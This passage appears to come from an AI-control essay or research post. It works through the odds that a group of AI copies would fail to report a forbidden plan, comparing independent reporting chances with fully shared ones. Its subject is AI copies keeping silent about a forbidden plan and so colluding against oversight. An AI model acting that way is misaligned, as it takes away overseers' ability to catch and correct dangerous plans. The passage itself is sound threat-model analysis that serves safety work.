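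How much the copies' differences hinder a forbidden plan depends on whether they affect each copy's decision to report it. Suppose each copy in a group has a 1 percent chance of reporting the plan. If the chances are independent, the probability that no copy reports it is 37 percent in a group of 100 and less than 1 percent in a group of 500. If the tendency is entirely shared, so that either all the copies would report the plan or none would, that probability is 99 percent regardless of group size. Different prompts and memories therefore make the group safer in this respect only if they change which copies would report the plan. If they change only which bugs each copy fixes, a group of 500 could be as unlikely to report it as a single copy.
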